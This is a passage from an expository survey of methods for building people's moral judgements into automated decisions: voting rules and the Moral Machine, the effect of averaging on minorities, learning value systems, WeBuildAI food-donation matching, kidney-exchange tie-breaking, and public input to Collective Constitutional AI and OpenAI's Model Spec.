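Noothigattu and colleagues use a property they call swap-dominance to avoid the problem of voting rules disagreeing. Option *a* swap-dominates option *b* if every ranking that places *a* above *b* is at least as common as the same ranking with *a* and *b* exchanged. For example, "*a*, *c*, *b*" must be at least as common as "*b*, *c*, *a*". A voting rule is swap-dominance efficient if, whenever it selects *b*, it also selects every option that swap-dominates *b*.

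Any voting rule meets this condition if it treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. The Borda count, Copeland and plurality (which selects the option with the most first places) all do. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an option with a higher average utility always swap-dominates one with a lower average utility. The option with the highest score under the averaged weights therefore wins or ties for first under all of these rules.

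This makes the decision fast. With ten options, the car calculates ten weighted sums and picks the largest, whereas applying a voting rule directly would require the probability of each of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. The Borda count and Copeland also become stable in this setting, meaning removing unchosen options does not change the choice.

This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which assumes that a rule must work for every combination of rankings. The summary model gives each option one average utility plus independent noise, so it produces only combinations without majority cycles. The voters' own rankings may still contain a cycle, but averaging their weights removes it before the voting rule is applied.

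Fioravanti and colleagues extend the result by replacing swap-dominance with two weaker and more familiar ideas. Under pairwise majority dominance, *a* is better than *b* if at least as many voters prefer *a* to *b* as prefer *b* to *a*. Under position dominance, *a* is better than *b* if, for every position in the ranking, at least as many voters place *a* there or higher as place *b* there or higher. The two can conflict. In the table of eleven voters, A dominates B by majority, but B dominates A by position. When ballots are unrestricted, seven well-known rules can select an option while leaving out another that beats or ties with it head to head.

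Fioravanti and colleagues show that these conflicts disappear when the votes come from a random-utility model with independent noise from a family of distributions that includes the normal, Poisson, gamma and binomial. Both kinds of dominance then give the same order, many voting rules select the same option, and the choice is stable. They argue that a designer can defend the machine's decision by citing the good properties of all these rules. The strength of this defence depends on how well the model describes the votes. The defence also addresses only the choice of voting rule, and in the system of Noothigattu and colleagues, averaging determines how much each voter's opinion counts before the rule is applied.

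### What the accuracy figures measure

To measure how much averaging affects the decisions, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with those of a slower method on 3,000 test dilemmas. The slower method repeatedly picked a voter at random and drew a ranking from that voter's model, then applied the Borda count to all the rankings. The two methods chose the same option in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options and 95.1 per cent of those with ten.

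Both sides of this comparison come from fitted models, so the figures do not measure how often the car's choice would match the voters' own. The test would also miss the reversal in the three-voter example. Rankings drawn from those three models favour the single pedestrian about 54 per cent of the time, so the summary model would count as correct even though two of the three voters lean towards the other option.

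Noothigattu and colleagues tested the learning stage on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the learned weights produced the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 per cent. The Moral Machine has more features than either test and fewer than half as many answers per person as even the 30-comparison tests. Kim and colleagues later eased this shortage of answers by assuming that individual weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help to estimate each person's weights. This improved predictions of people's choices on the Moral Machine data.

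### Averaging and minorities

Averaging people's weights may treat some groups badly, even when everyone's weights are known perfectly. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine this with a simple model. The population consists of a majority and a minority, and everyone in a group has the same weights. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, so neither group gains influence by being more consistent. The angle between the arrows measures disagreement, from 0° when the groups agree on everything to 180° when they agree on nothing. The machine follows the direction of the average arrow, in which each group counts in proportion to its size.

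Feffer and colleagues then consider only the cases on which the groups disagree, and ask how often the machine sides with the minority. The answer is always less than the minority's share of the population, and it falls as disagreement grows. For a minority of 30 per cent, their model gives these figures:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases in which the minority prevails |
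|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

The minority thus loses influence as its views differ more from the majority's. When the two arrows are nearly opposite, including the minority's in the average mostly shortens the majority's arrow, which has no effect because the machine uses only its direction.

These results assume honest answers. By misreporting its preferences, the majority can always get its way completely. Suppose the majority cares only about the number of people spared, and the minority, again 30 per cent, cares only about legal crossing. As weights for number and legality, their true preferences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). If both groups are honest, the average is (0.7, 0.3), so legality carries some weight. But if the majority reports (0.90, −0.43), pretending to favour people who cross illegally, the average becomes (0.63,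 0) and legality no longer counts.

Feffer and colleagues treat this as a game and look for an equilibrium, a pair of reports that neither group can improve on by changing its own. Whenever an equilibrium exists, the majority prevails in every disputed case. None exists if the groups are close in size and nearly opposed. With a minority of 30 per cent, the equilibrium disappears once the angle between the groups reaches about 155°, and with a minority of 45 per cent, once it reaches about 125°. They argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate their reports, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

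It is less clear how far this applies to the Moral Machine, whose visitors answered random dilemmas, could not enter weights directly and had little reason to think that a car would ever act on their answers. They would have an incentive to answer strategically if a manufacturer or regulator announced that it would use the answers. The less-than-proportional influence does not depend on strategic answers. Feffer and colleagues say that it is unrealistic to assume, as they do, that everyone in a group has the same preferences, but that the problem remains when preferences vary.

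They also compare other ways of combining the weights:

| Method | Minority's share of disputed cases if everyone is honest | Can a group gain by misreporting in this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Less than its share of the population | Yes |
| Median of each weight | None | No |
| Random dictatorship | Equal to its share of the population, on average | No |

The median takes the middle value reported for each feature, which in this model is always the majority's value. A different median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported arrows, is open to manipulation in general. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It gives people no reason to lie, since anyone's report might decide the outcome, but economists have objected that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. Picking a new person for each dilemma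 would make identical cars act differently in identical situations, and picking one person for the whole fleet would apply that person's morality to every car.

The comparison depends on what a minority is owed. A strict majoritarian may see nothing wrong with the median, since a majority can win every vote without breaking the rules of majority voting. Feffer and colleagues regard a majority always winning as a failing, and doubt that a better formula would be enough to fix it. They call for ways for stakeholders with conflicting values to debate and try to reconcile those values before anyone combines their views.

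### Whether people fit the model

A random-utility model predicts that people will sometimes contradict themselves. In the first example, where the person spares the larger group 62 per cent of the time, the chance of getting different answers on two occasions is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 47 per cent. Inconsistent answers alone are therefore not evidence against the model. But reversals should be frequent when two options have nearly equal utilities and rare when their utilities are far apart. If people often reverse choices that the model treats as easy, the features leave out something that affects those choices, and the model is counting its effect as noise.

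Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some visitors to the website may have been poorly informed or in a hurry, and expect much of this noise to cancel out when the system combines their answers. Combining answers cancels out random errors, but not an influence that pushes everyone the same way. Feffer and colleagues note that judgements about such dilemmas are often sensitive to subtle details of the context. If the wording or the picture makes one option look worse, 1.3 million answers will reproduce that effect precisely. The system also handles changes of mind badly, because someone who first cares mainly about numbers and later mainly about legality will receive weights somewhere in between, which describe neither view. The average visitor answered only about one session's worth of dilemmas, which is little evidence of whether that person would answer the same way a month later.

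The formula may also be too simple. It adds a separate weight for each feature, so it cannot represent the view that being a child should matter more for pedestrians than for passengers. It also leaves out reasons that the data don't record. As Noothigattu and colleagues point out, the Moral Machine records gender and profession, which many people think should not decide who lives, but not how likely or how serious each injury is.

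More answers from better-informed people improve predictions. In an application to food donations, where the voters were people involved in the service and many answered up to 100 questions, the models predicted their choices with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Researchers cannot tell from this figure alone how much of the remaining error comes from people's inconsistency, which no model could predict, and how much comes from a wrong formula. To separate the two, they have to ask the same people the same questions again.

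A model can also predict a choice without describing the reasoning behind it. In *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral judgement comes mainly from quick intuitions rather than deliberate weighing. They suppose that a weighted sum can still represent the resulting judgements accurately enough for a machine to use, and plan to test this in real situations.

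### Learning what values mean

The Moral Machine system weighs concrete features, such as the number of athletes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues aim to learn weights for values such as sustainability or comfort, which people can recognise as reasons. To do this, they need to learn each value's "grounding", which is its meaning in a particular domain, expressed as a score for how well each option promotes it. They also need to learn each person's "value system", which is how strongly that person weighs the values.

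They illustrate the difference with a driver choosing between two routes. The short route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, because traffic jams waste fuel. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If the driver weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the totals are

City centre: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

Motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

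The driver should take the motorway, even though the city centre scores better on the value that matters more to the driver. As Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note, this result depends on the units. Halving the unit of efficiency would double its scores, the totals would become −9.2 and −9.6, and the city centre would win with the same weights. So "twice as important" has no definite meaning until the grounding is fixed.

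Their method learns the groundings from experts, who say how much better one course of action is than another with respect to a single value. Observing only people's choices would not be enough, because someone who always picks *a* from *a*, *b* and *c* never shows how *b* compares with *c*. The method then searches for the weights that would lead a person to behave as observed.

The tests used simulated agents with known weights. In a firefighting simulation with two values, professionalism and proximity, the method recovered the agents' weights almost exactly and predicted their preferences between courses of action more than 99 per cent of the time. In a simulation based on part of Shanghai's road network, it reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly but sometimes found the wrong weights. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so drivers with different priorities may take the same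 route. A machine with the wrong weights could predict a driver's route correctly but give the wrong reason for it, and its predictions might fail where the fastest route is not the one that uses the least fuel. The tests were also easier than real use because the program had direct access to the agents' decision rules, instead of having to estimate them from a limited record of behaviour.

### One society, several value systems

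Feffer and colleagues use a model to show that a single set of average weights misrepresents a divided population. Noothigattu and colleagues suggested summarising voters with a few models instead of one. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that a society largely agrees on what each value means but that groups within it weigh the values differently. Their program learns one shared meaning for each value, sorts people into groups and finds a set of weights for each group.

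For pairwise choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same structure as the Thurstone–Mosteller model but a different noise distribution:

P(x over z) = e^A(x) / (e^A(x) + e^A(z))

Here A(x) is the option's score, either for one value or for the weighted combination. A difference of 0.3 gives a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in the earlier example.

Two measures guide the sorting. Representativeness is 1 minus the average share of a person's stated preferences that their group's value system gets wrong. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. Suppose six of ten travellers care mainly about time and four mainly about comfort, and the two outlooks conflict in 40 per cent of comparisons. A single value system that fits the six perfectly has a representativeness of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. Two value systems raise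 this to 1, with a conciseness of 0.4. Ten value systems would also score 1 on representativeness, but conciseness would drop to 0 because several would be identical. A designer should also look at the worst-served group, because the single system scores 0.84 even though it is wrong about 40 per cent of the choices of four travellers.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues apply this method to real data on people's choices of train route, and examine whether the learned value systems reflect travellers' stated purposes, such as business or shopping. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to step-by-step decisions in a Markov decision process. The program learns a way of acting for each group from people's comparisons of whole sequences of actions, and the paper tests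 this in two artificial environments.

A shared grounding is more plausible in some fields than in others. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as a field with near-consensus on what the values mean. They also mention fairness, which one person may understand as balanced give and take and another as an equal division of work. A program that treats these two meanings as the same may misclassify a disagreement about meaning as a difference in priorities.

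Separate value systems work well where each person can get their own decision, as with route advice. A car that must choose between two groups of pedestrians makes one decision for everyone. Even if it represents five outlooks accurately, it still needs a rule for combining them, so the problems of majority dominance return.

### Can a vote justify a decision?

The most basic objection to all these systems is that a moral judgement is not right merely because many people hold it. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that where nobody can specify the correct principles, a machine can use an approximation of them that society agrees on. They also cite a suggestion by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combined judgements might be morally better than any individual's, because personal mistakes cancel out.

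That suggestion works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a shared prejudice. The Moral Machine varied the characters' gender, age and fitness. If most visitors placed a lower value on the lives of overweight people, averaging would keep that bias, and a larger sample would only measure it more precisely. As Takeshita and colleagues object, a system built on common opinion cannot correct that opinion.

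A defender of voting can reply that its purpose is legitimacy. Self-driving cars need some rule for these cases, and reasonable people disagree about what it should be. If engineers impose their own theory, the people who bear the risk have no say. A fair vote gives them a say and can justify the result even to those who think it mistaken, much as an election gives authority to a government that many citizens voted against. A defender who argues this way gives up the claim that the majority is morally right, so examples of popular error do not refute the argument.

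It does, however, have requirements that the Moral Machine does not meet. Legitimacy depends on who votes, and visitors to a website are not a representative sample of the people a car might hit. Feffer and colleagues cite a study in which Swiss residents' preferences about self-driving cars differed from those of people in other countries, so a worldwide average may lack authority in Switzerland. Voters should also know what they are deciding, but the website's original purpose was to study opinions. And a minority has less reason to accept a procedure that gives it less than its share of influence.

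Elections also operate within limits, such as constitutional rights, that a majority cannot simply vote away. Noothigattu and colleagues propose adding similar limits to their system over time, in the form of ethical and legal principles, and letting the vote decide only what those principles leave open. A principle that forbids choosing by gender, for example, would remove gender from the calculation, whatever weight the voters gave it. Someone would still have to decide which principles to add, and the vote cannot give them the authority to do so if the principles are meant to limit the vote.

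## Systems designed with the people they affect

Visitors to the Moral Machine website had no particular connection to any car that might one day follow their answers. Other researchers have consulted people with a more definite stake in a decision, or a cross-section of the public, and have built their answers into a working program or a realistic simulation. In the most thorough attempt, a food charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipients each built a model of their own views.

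### Matching food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit organisation in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors offer it surplus food, a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations and often picked whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The staff wanted to send more food to places with greater need, but this could mean longer drives, and they did not know how to balance need against distance.

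The researchers recruited 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six people from donor organisations. All but one were white. The clients who eat the food took no part, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually do not know how the food reaches them, and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

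The researchers first decided which facts the algorithm should use. In earlier interviews, people involved in the service had named the factors that mattered to them, and the researchers kept the eight that came up most often and for which there was reliable data. These were travel time, the type of food, the number of clients an organisation serves, the poverty, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood, and how recently and how often it had received donations. The researchers left out an organisation's type and address, which might have indicated its clients' race, gender or age.

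Each participant then chose between two possible recipients in 40 to 50 random pairs, and a program used the Thurstone–Mosteller model to fit weights to the answers. In a second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor. Finally, they answered 50 new questions, saw both models without being told which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Of the 15 people who reached this stage, ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. The other eight had dropped out, mostly after a single session, and their learned models represented them in the final system.

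For the 14 people with complete results, the median learned model predicted 88 per cent of the new answers and the median hand-written rule predicted 78 per cent. The learned models ranged from 56 to 94 per cent. One participant, the director of a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule, which matched 76 per cent of his answers, over a learned model that matched 90 per cent, because he thought policy should follow from principles and distrusted his answers to individual cases.

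One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote rules for one model, but favoured short drives when she compared pairs of recipients to train another. The comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She chose the trained model because she found it more practical. If she had only written rules, the vote cast in her name would have reflected a different moral view.

### Counting the votes

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. In each ranking, a recipient scores one point for every recipient below it.

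The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought this should depend on people's roles. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Lee and colleagues divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each staff member's model had about 15 votes out of 100 and each recipient's had 3.

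An invented case shows how much these shares can matter. Suppose staff and donors rank a nearby pantry first, a shelter second and a distant pantry in a poor district third, while recipients and volunteers rank them in reverse order.

| | Votes | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
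| Donors | 11 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 114 | 100 | 86 |

The nearby pantry wins, but if each of the 23 models had one vote, the distant pantry would win with 28 points, against 23 for the shelter and 18 for the nearby pantry.

The algorithm recommends organisations, and a dispatcher makes the final choice. The dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with each one's Borda score, its average rank in each stakeholder group and the factors on which it stands out. Nearly all participants were glad that a person kept this role, since a dispatcher might know things that aren't in the data.

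### What changed in the allocation

To see what difference the algorithm would make, the researchers replayed five months of records from 2018, covering 1,760 donations and 380 eligible recipients.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
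| Gini index (0 = equal shares, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The staff's dilemma was milder on these figures than they had feared, because food could go to needier places without longer drives. The even spread is not a great achievement in itself, since picking recipients at random, which ignores need, gave a still more equal Gini index of 32. The replay also applied only some of dispatchers' usual limits, such as opening hours, and a dispatcher who chose freely from the twelve recommendations might bring back some of the old pattern.

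The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of participation, because it did not include an algorithm that the staff or a programmer had designed alone using the same eight factors. Such an algorithm might have done as well, since almost any rule that gives weight to poverty and to time since the last donation would spread food more widely than dispatchers choosing for convenience.

In the interviews, all the participants said that the effort to include different groups increased their trust in the algorithm and the organisation. Eight came to see 412 Food Rescue more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. The staff discovered that their own models differed, for example on whether to favour large or medium-sized organisations, and that volunteers cared less about travel time than the staff had assumed. One volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after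 seeing that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, though she still considered the algorithm fair.

The participants had volunteered for a long project and spoke to the researchers who ran it. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust its developers. An organisation that took no part doesn't have that reason to trust it. The participants' approval of the Borda count is also weak evidence for that rule, since three of them could not think of an alternative.

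Recipient organisations stood to gain from the result, so they might have built models that favoured organisations like their own. Lee and colleagues think it practically impossible to profit from this, because each model has only a small share of the votes in many unpredictable decisions. They add that this needs testing in real use. Their argument is stronger for one person acting alone than for a group with a common interest, such as large pantries, which could try to raise the weight given to size in every decision.

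When the paper was published, the team had connected the tool to the charity's record system and planned to deploy it, but had only tried it with participants in study sessions. Later researchers have taken up the voting method. *The End Justifies the Mean*, a 2026 paper that cites WeBuildAI, proposes a ranking rule for proportional results over a sequence of decisions. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a Borda vote among AI models that different people have contributed to a shared system, but the researchers assembled and ran their test systems centrally and did not put collective governance into practice.

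### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, several such pairs trade donors. The operations in a cycle of trades have to happen at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney, and exchanges usually limit a cycle to between two and four pairs. There are still too many possible combinations for people to search, so several countries use algorithms. A committee often sets the priorities in these algorithms, and may do so in an ad hoc and opaque way.

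In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) aimed to derive the algorithm's priorities from people's moral judgements. They surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rather than patients, donors or doctors, and presented the study as a proof of concept.

In the first survey, 100 workers each named four patient attributes that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 in favour and 10 against, although the survey had given it as an example. Behaviour that affects health, such as diet or drug use, had 53 in favour and 5 against, and general health had 44 in favour and 9 against. The researchers kept these three and dropped everything less popular, including whether a patient has dependants, which 18 workers had wanted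 to count.

They then gave each attribute two possible values, which produced eight patient profiles. In a second survey, 289 workers saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a score for each profile. In this model, the probability that a respondent picks one profile over another is the first profile's score divided by the sum of both scores.

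| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
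| 70 | 5 drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that a randomly chosen respondent would pick the first profile over the second with a probability of 1 / 1.236, or 81 per cent. The healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank scored higher than the 30-year-old with both a drinking habit and a history of cancer.

The algorithm uses these scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients that any matching can serve, then chooses the matching of that size with the highest total score. Suppose one patient can trade with either of two others, and neither of those two has another possible match. The algorithm matches the one with the higher score, and the other has to wait. But it will never help one high-scoring patient in place of two others, however low their scores. Freedman and colleagues imposed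 this limit because they had never asked respondents to compare different numbers of patients.

The researchers tested the method in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching, with a pool modelled where possible on the national exchange in the United States. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. Patients of every profile had roughly this chance without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, it matched patients with the first profile nearly twice as often as those with the last.

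Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Other pairs found a match at similar rates with or without the scores. The scores would therefore hurt a heavy drinker with type O blood much more than one whose blood type is easy to match. Survey participants were not asked whether a policy should have this effect, and the researchers take no position on it.

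The exact scores mattered much less than their order. The researchers replaced them with values spaced evenly from 1 down to 0.993 and got nearly the same matches. This was true of the simulated pool but need not be true of others. Suppose two matchings tie, one with the first and last profiles in the table and the other with two patients of the second profile. The survey scores favour the first matching by 1.003 to 0.472, but the evenly spaced values favour the second by 1.998 to 1.993. Such ties seem to have been too rare, or too evenly balanced, to affect the overall results.

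Nobody has used the weights to allocate real kidneys, and Freedman and colleagues advise against it. They say a real exchange would need more than two values for an attribute such as age, expert advice on questions like the outlook after skin cancer, and representatives of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They also doubt there is an obvious mix of people to consult, since medical training does not help anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) uses survey data from the same group at Duke University to examine how to account for differences between respondents, which are lost in a single set of scores.

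### A constitution written by the public

The food charity and the kidney exchange each make one kind of decision, so a short list of factors can describe the options. A language model answers too many kinds of question for such a list, so developers write general rules in plain language instead. Two projects have asked members of the public to help write these rules.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and the AI company Anthropic ran the first of these. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) builds on a training method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and the model learns to prefer whichever of two responses fits a principle better.

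A survey company recruited 1,002 adults in the United States, representative of the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race with the company's tools, and they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, offensive or irrelevant entries, and requests that training could not meet, such as asking the AI to report crimes, which left 275 statements.

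To choose among them, the researchers did not simply count votes. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups by how they vote, and here it found two, with roughly two thirds and one third of the participants. The researchers scored each statement *s* by its "group-aware consensus":

GAC(s) = Πg P(agree | g, s)

This score multiplies together the shares of each group *g* that agree with a statement. Suppose 98 per cent of the larger group and 65 per cent of the smaller agree with one statement, and 86 per cent of both agree with another. Overall support is about 86 per cent in both cases, but the first statement scores 0.98 × 0.65 = 0.64 and the second 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The researchers added statements in descending order of score until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest score included was about 0.72, so only the second statement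 would have been included.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, calls this process a kind of majority rule. This is partly fair, because the public's constitution contains only what most participants supported. But the threshold meant that a statement needed at least about 72 per cent support in each group to pass, which gave the smaller group far more influence than a simple vote would have. A minority too small or too scattered to form its own opinion group did not have this protection.

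The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The two models scored almost equally on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, gender and race, though according to the paper, such tests can miss the harm they are meant to measure.

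Human raters who compared the models found little difference in helpfulness. According to the paper's text, the model with Anthropic's constitution led by 22 Elo points on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, although a table labels the same scores "harmfulness". The public's model matched Americans' survey answers less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. It was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

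These differences suggest that the public's principles influenced the model, but the researchers did not directly measure how well it followed them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows the individual principles in its constitution. The two models were also experimental, and Anthropic's product at the time, Claude Instant 1.2, served only as a reference.

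### Public views on OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the company's existing rulebook for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree and showed participants four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, explained their choices, and rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. Each person did this for 5 to 20 prompts, without reading the Model Spec or proposing rules for it. A language model, the "Model Spec Ranker", then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

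People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50 per cent of the time, and two rankings of four responses that differ only in the order of two neighbours would agree on five of the six pairs, or 83 per cent. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation of the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect that training rather than the document's wording.

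OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that made the ranker agree more closely with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed subtleties that the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method would be hard to apply to many more people.

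OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some for the next version of the Model Spec, deferred others and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Reviewers considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as the risk that a more permissive rule could allow large-scale manipulation. OpenAI did not go back to the participants to check that the final proposals matched what they meant. The comparison of rankings also does not show how the changes affected its models' answers.

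Of the projects described here, this one contributed most directly to a company's rules for its products. OpenAI has continued the work with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from the crowd, so that researchers can see which response people preferred and why. Scores based on these criteria predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to build the scores.

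### How much power participants had

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects described as participatory vary widely and share no set of principles, so the description alone is little guide to how much influence participants had. Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the algorithm, from mediated participation, in which designers interpret the input and keep control of the result. By this distinction, WeBuildAI is direct and OpenAI's project is mediated. The other two fall in between, because respondents' choices passed through a fixed formula but researchers made many decisions before and after it.

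| | Deciding what counts | Setting weights | Blocking a result | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeBuildAI | Stakeholders named factors; researchers selected eight | Each participant, plus a joint decision on voting shares | No individual veto | Dispatcher |
| Kidney exchange | Online workers named attributes; researchers kept three | Online workers, through their choices | No | Algorithm, in simulation only |
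| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants wrote and voted on statements | None set | Either opinion group could keep a statement out | Researchers |
| OpenAI's project | OpenAI chose the prompts; participants could add criteria | None set | No | OpenAI |

Choosing the factors can matter more than setting their weights. If researchers leave out a factor, as happened with dependants in the kidney study, it has a weight of zero for everyone. Participants' influence also depends on who else has a say. At 412 Food Rescue, participants chose to give the staff the largest share of the votes because the staff knew the operation best. That was reasonable, but it meant that clients had no power and the staff, who already made the decisions, kept the most.

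The power to block a decision would be most valuable to people who expect to be outvoted. In these projects, the opinion groups on Polis came closest to having it. A group could keep a principle out of the constitution, but it could not add one or reject the finished model.

Consulting people without giving them power carries risks. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultations have no tangible result. Data & Society's *Participation, Agency, and Algorithmic Accountability* points to the risk that organisations will ignore public input, misuse it or cite it to justify bad outcomes. OpenAI's account at least shows that the company turned some proposals down. A charity or hospital could go further by telling participants beforehand which decisions their answers will settle and which it will make itself.

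### Moral theories and credences in these systems

None of these systems assigns credences to moral theories. The closest thing to an explicit theory is the kidney algorithm's first step, which values every transplant equally and maximises their number. This principle overrides the survey scores, and it came from the researchers and the existing practice of exchanges, not from the respondents. Freedman and colleagues call their method a hybrid because it combines learning from cases with minimal theory, namely a list of features that people consider morally relevant.

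WeBuildAI's voting shares look more like credences, since they are weights that sum to 1. They look even more like credences under Szabo and Modgil's reading, in which a credence can be the share of a group that supports a theory. But the shares belong to groups of people, whose models reflect both concern for need and practical knowledge about driving and opening hours. The staff's 46 per cent reflects their experience and responsibility, not the probability that their moral view is correct.

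The language model projects use explicit written principles rather than a theory that scores actions. Huang and colleagues considered weighting each statement by its level of consensus during training, which would have preserved the difference between a principle that almost everyone supported and one that only just passed. They decided against it to keep the two constitutions comparable. When two principles conflict, such as being as helpful as possible and avoiding harm, the model has to resolve the conflict without guidance from the vote.

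The systems also leave out most uncertainty about outcomes. In the kidney simulations, half of the planned matches fell through, as many do in real exchanges, but the algorithm counted planned matches without adjusting for each one's chance of success. Two matches with a 50 per cent chance each would therefore have counted for more than one certain match, although the expected number of completed matches is the same.

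## Choosing between actions when moral theories disagree

A designer who has several moral theories and a credence in each needs a rule for combining them into one choice. The best-known rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of an action's scores under each theory, weighted by the credence in that theory. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the default when the theories' scores share a common scale, and propose other rules for when they don't.

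### The case for expected choiceworthiness

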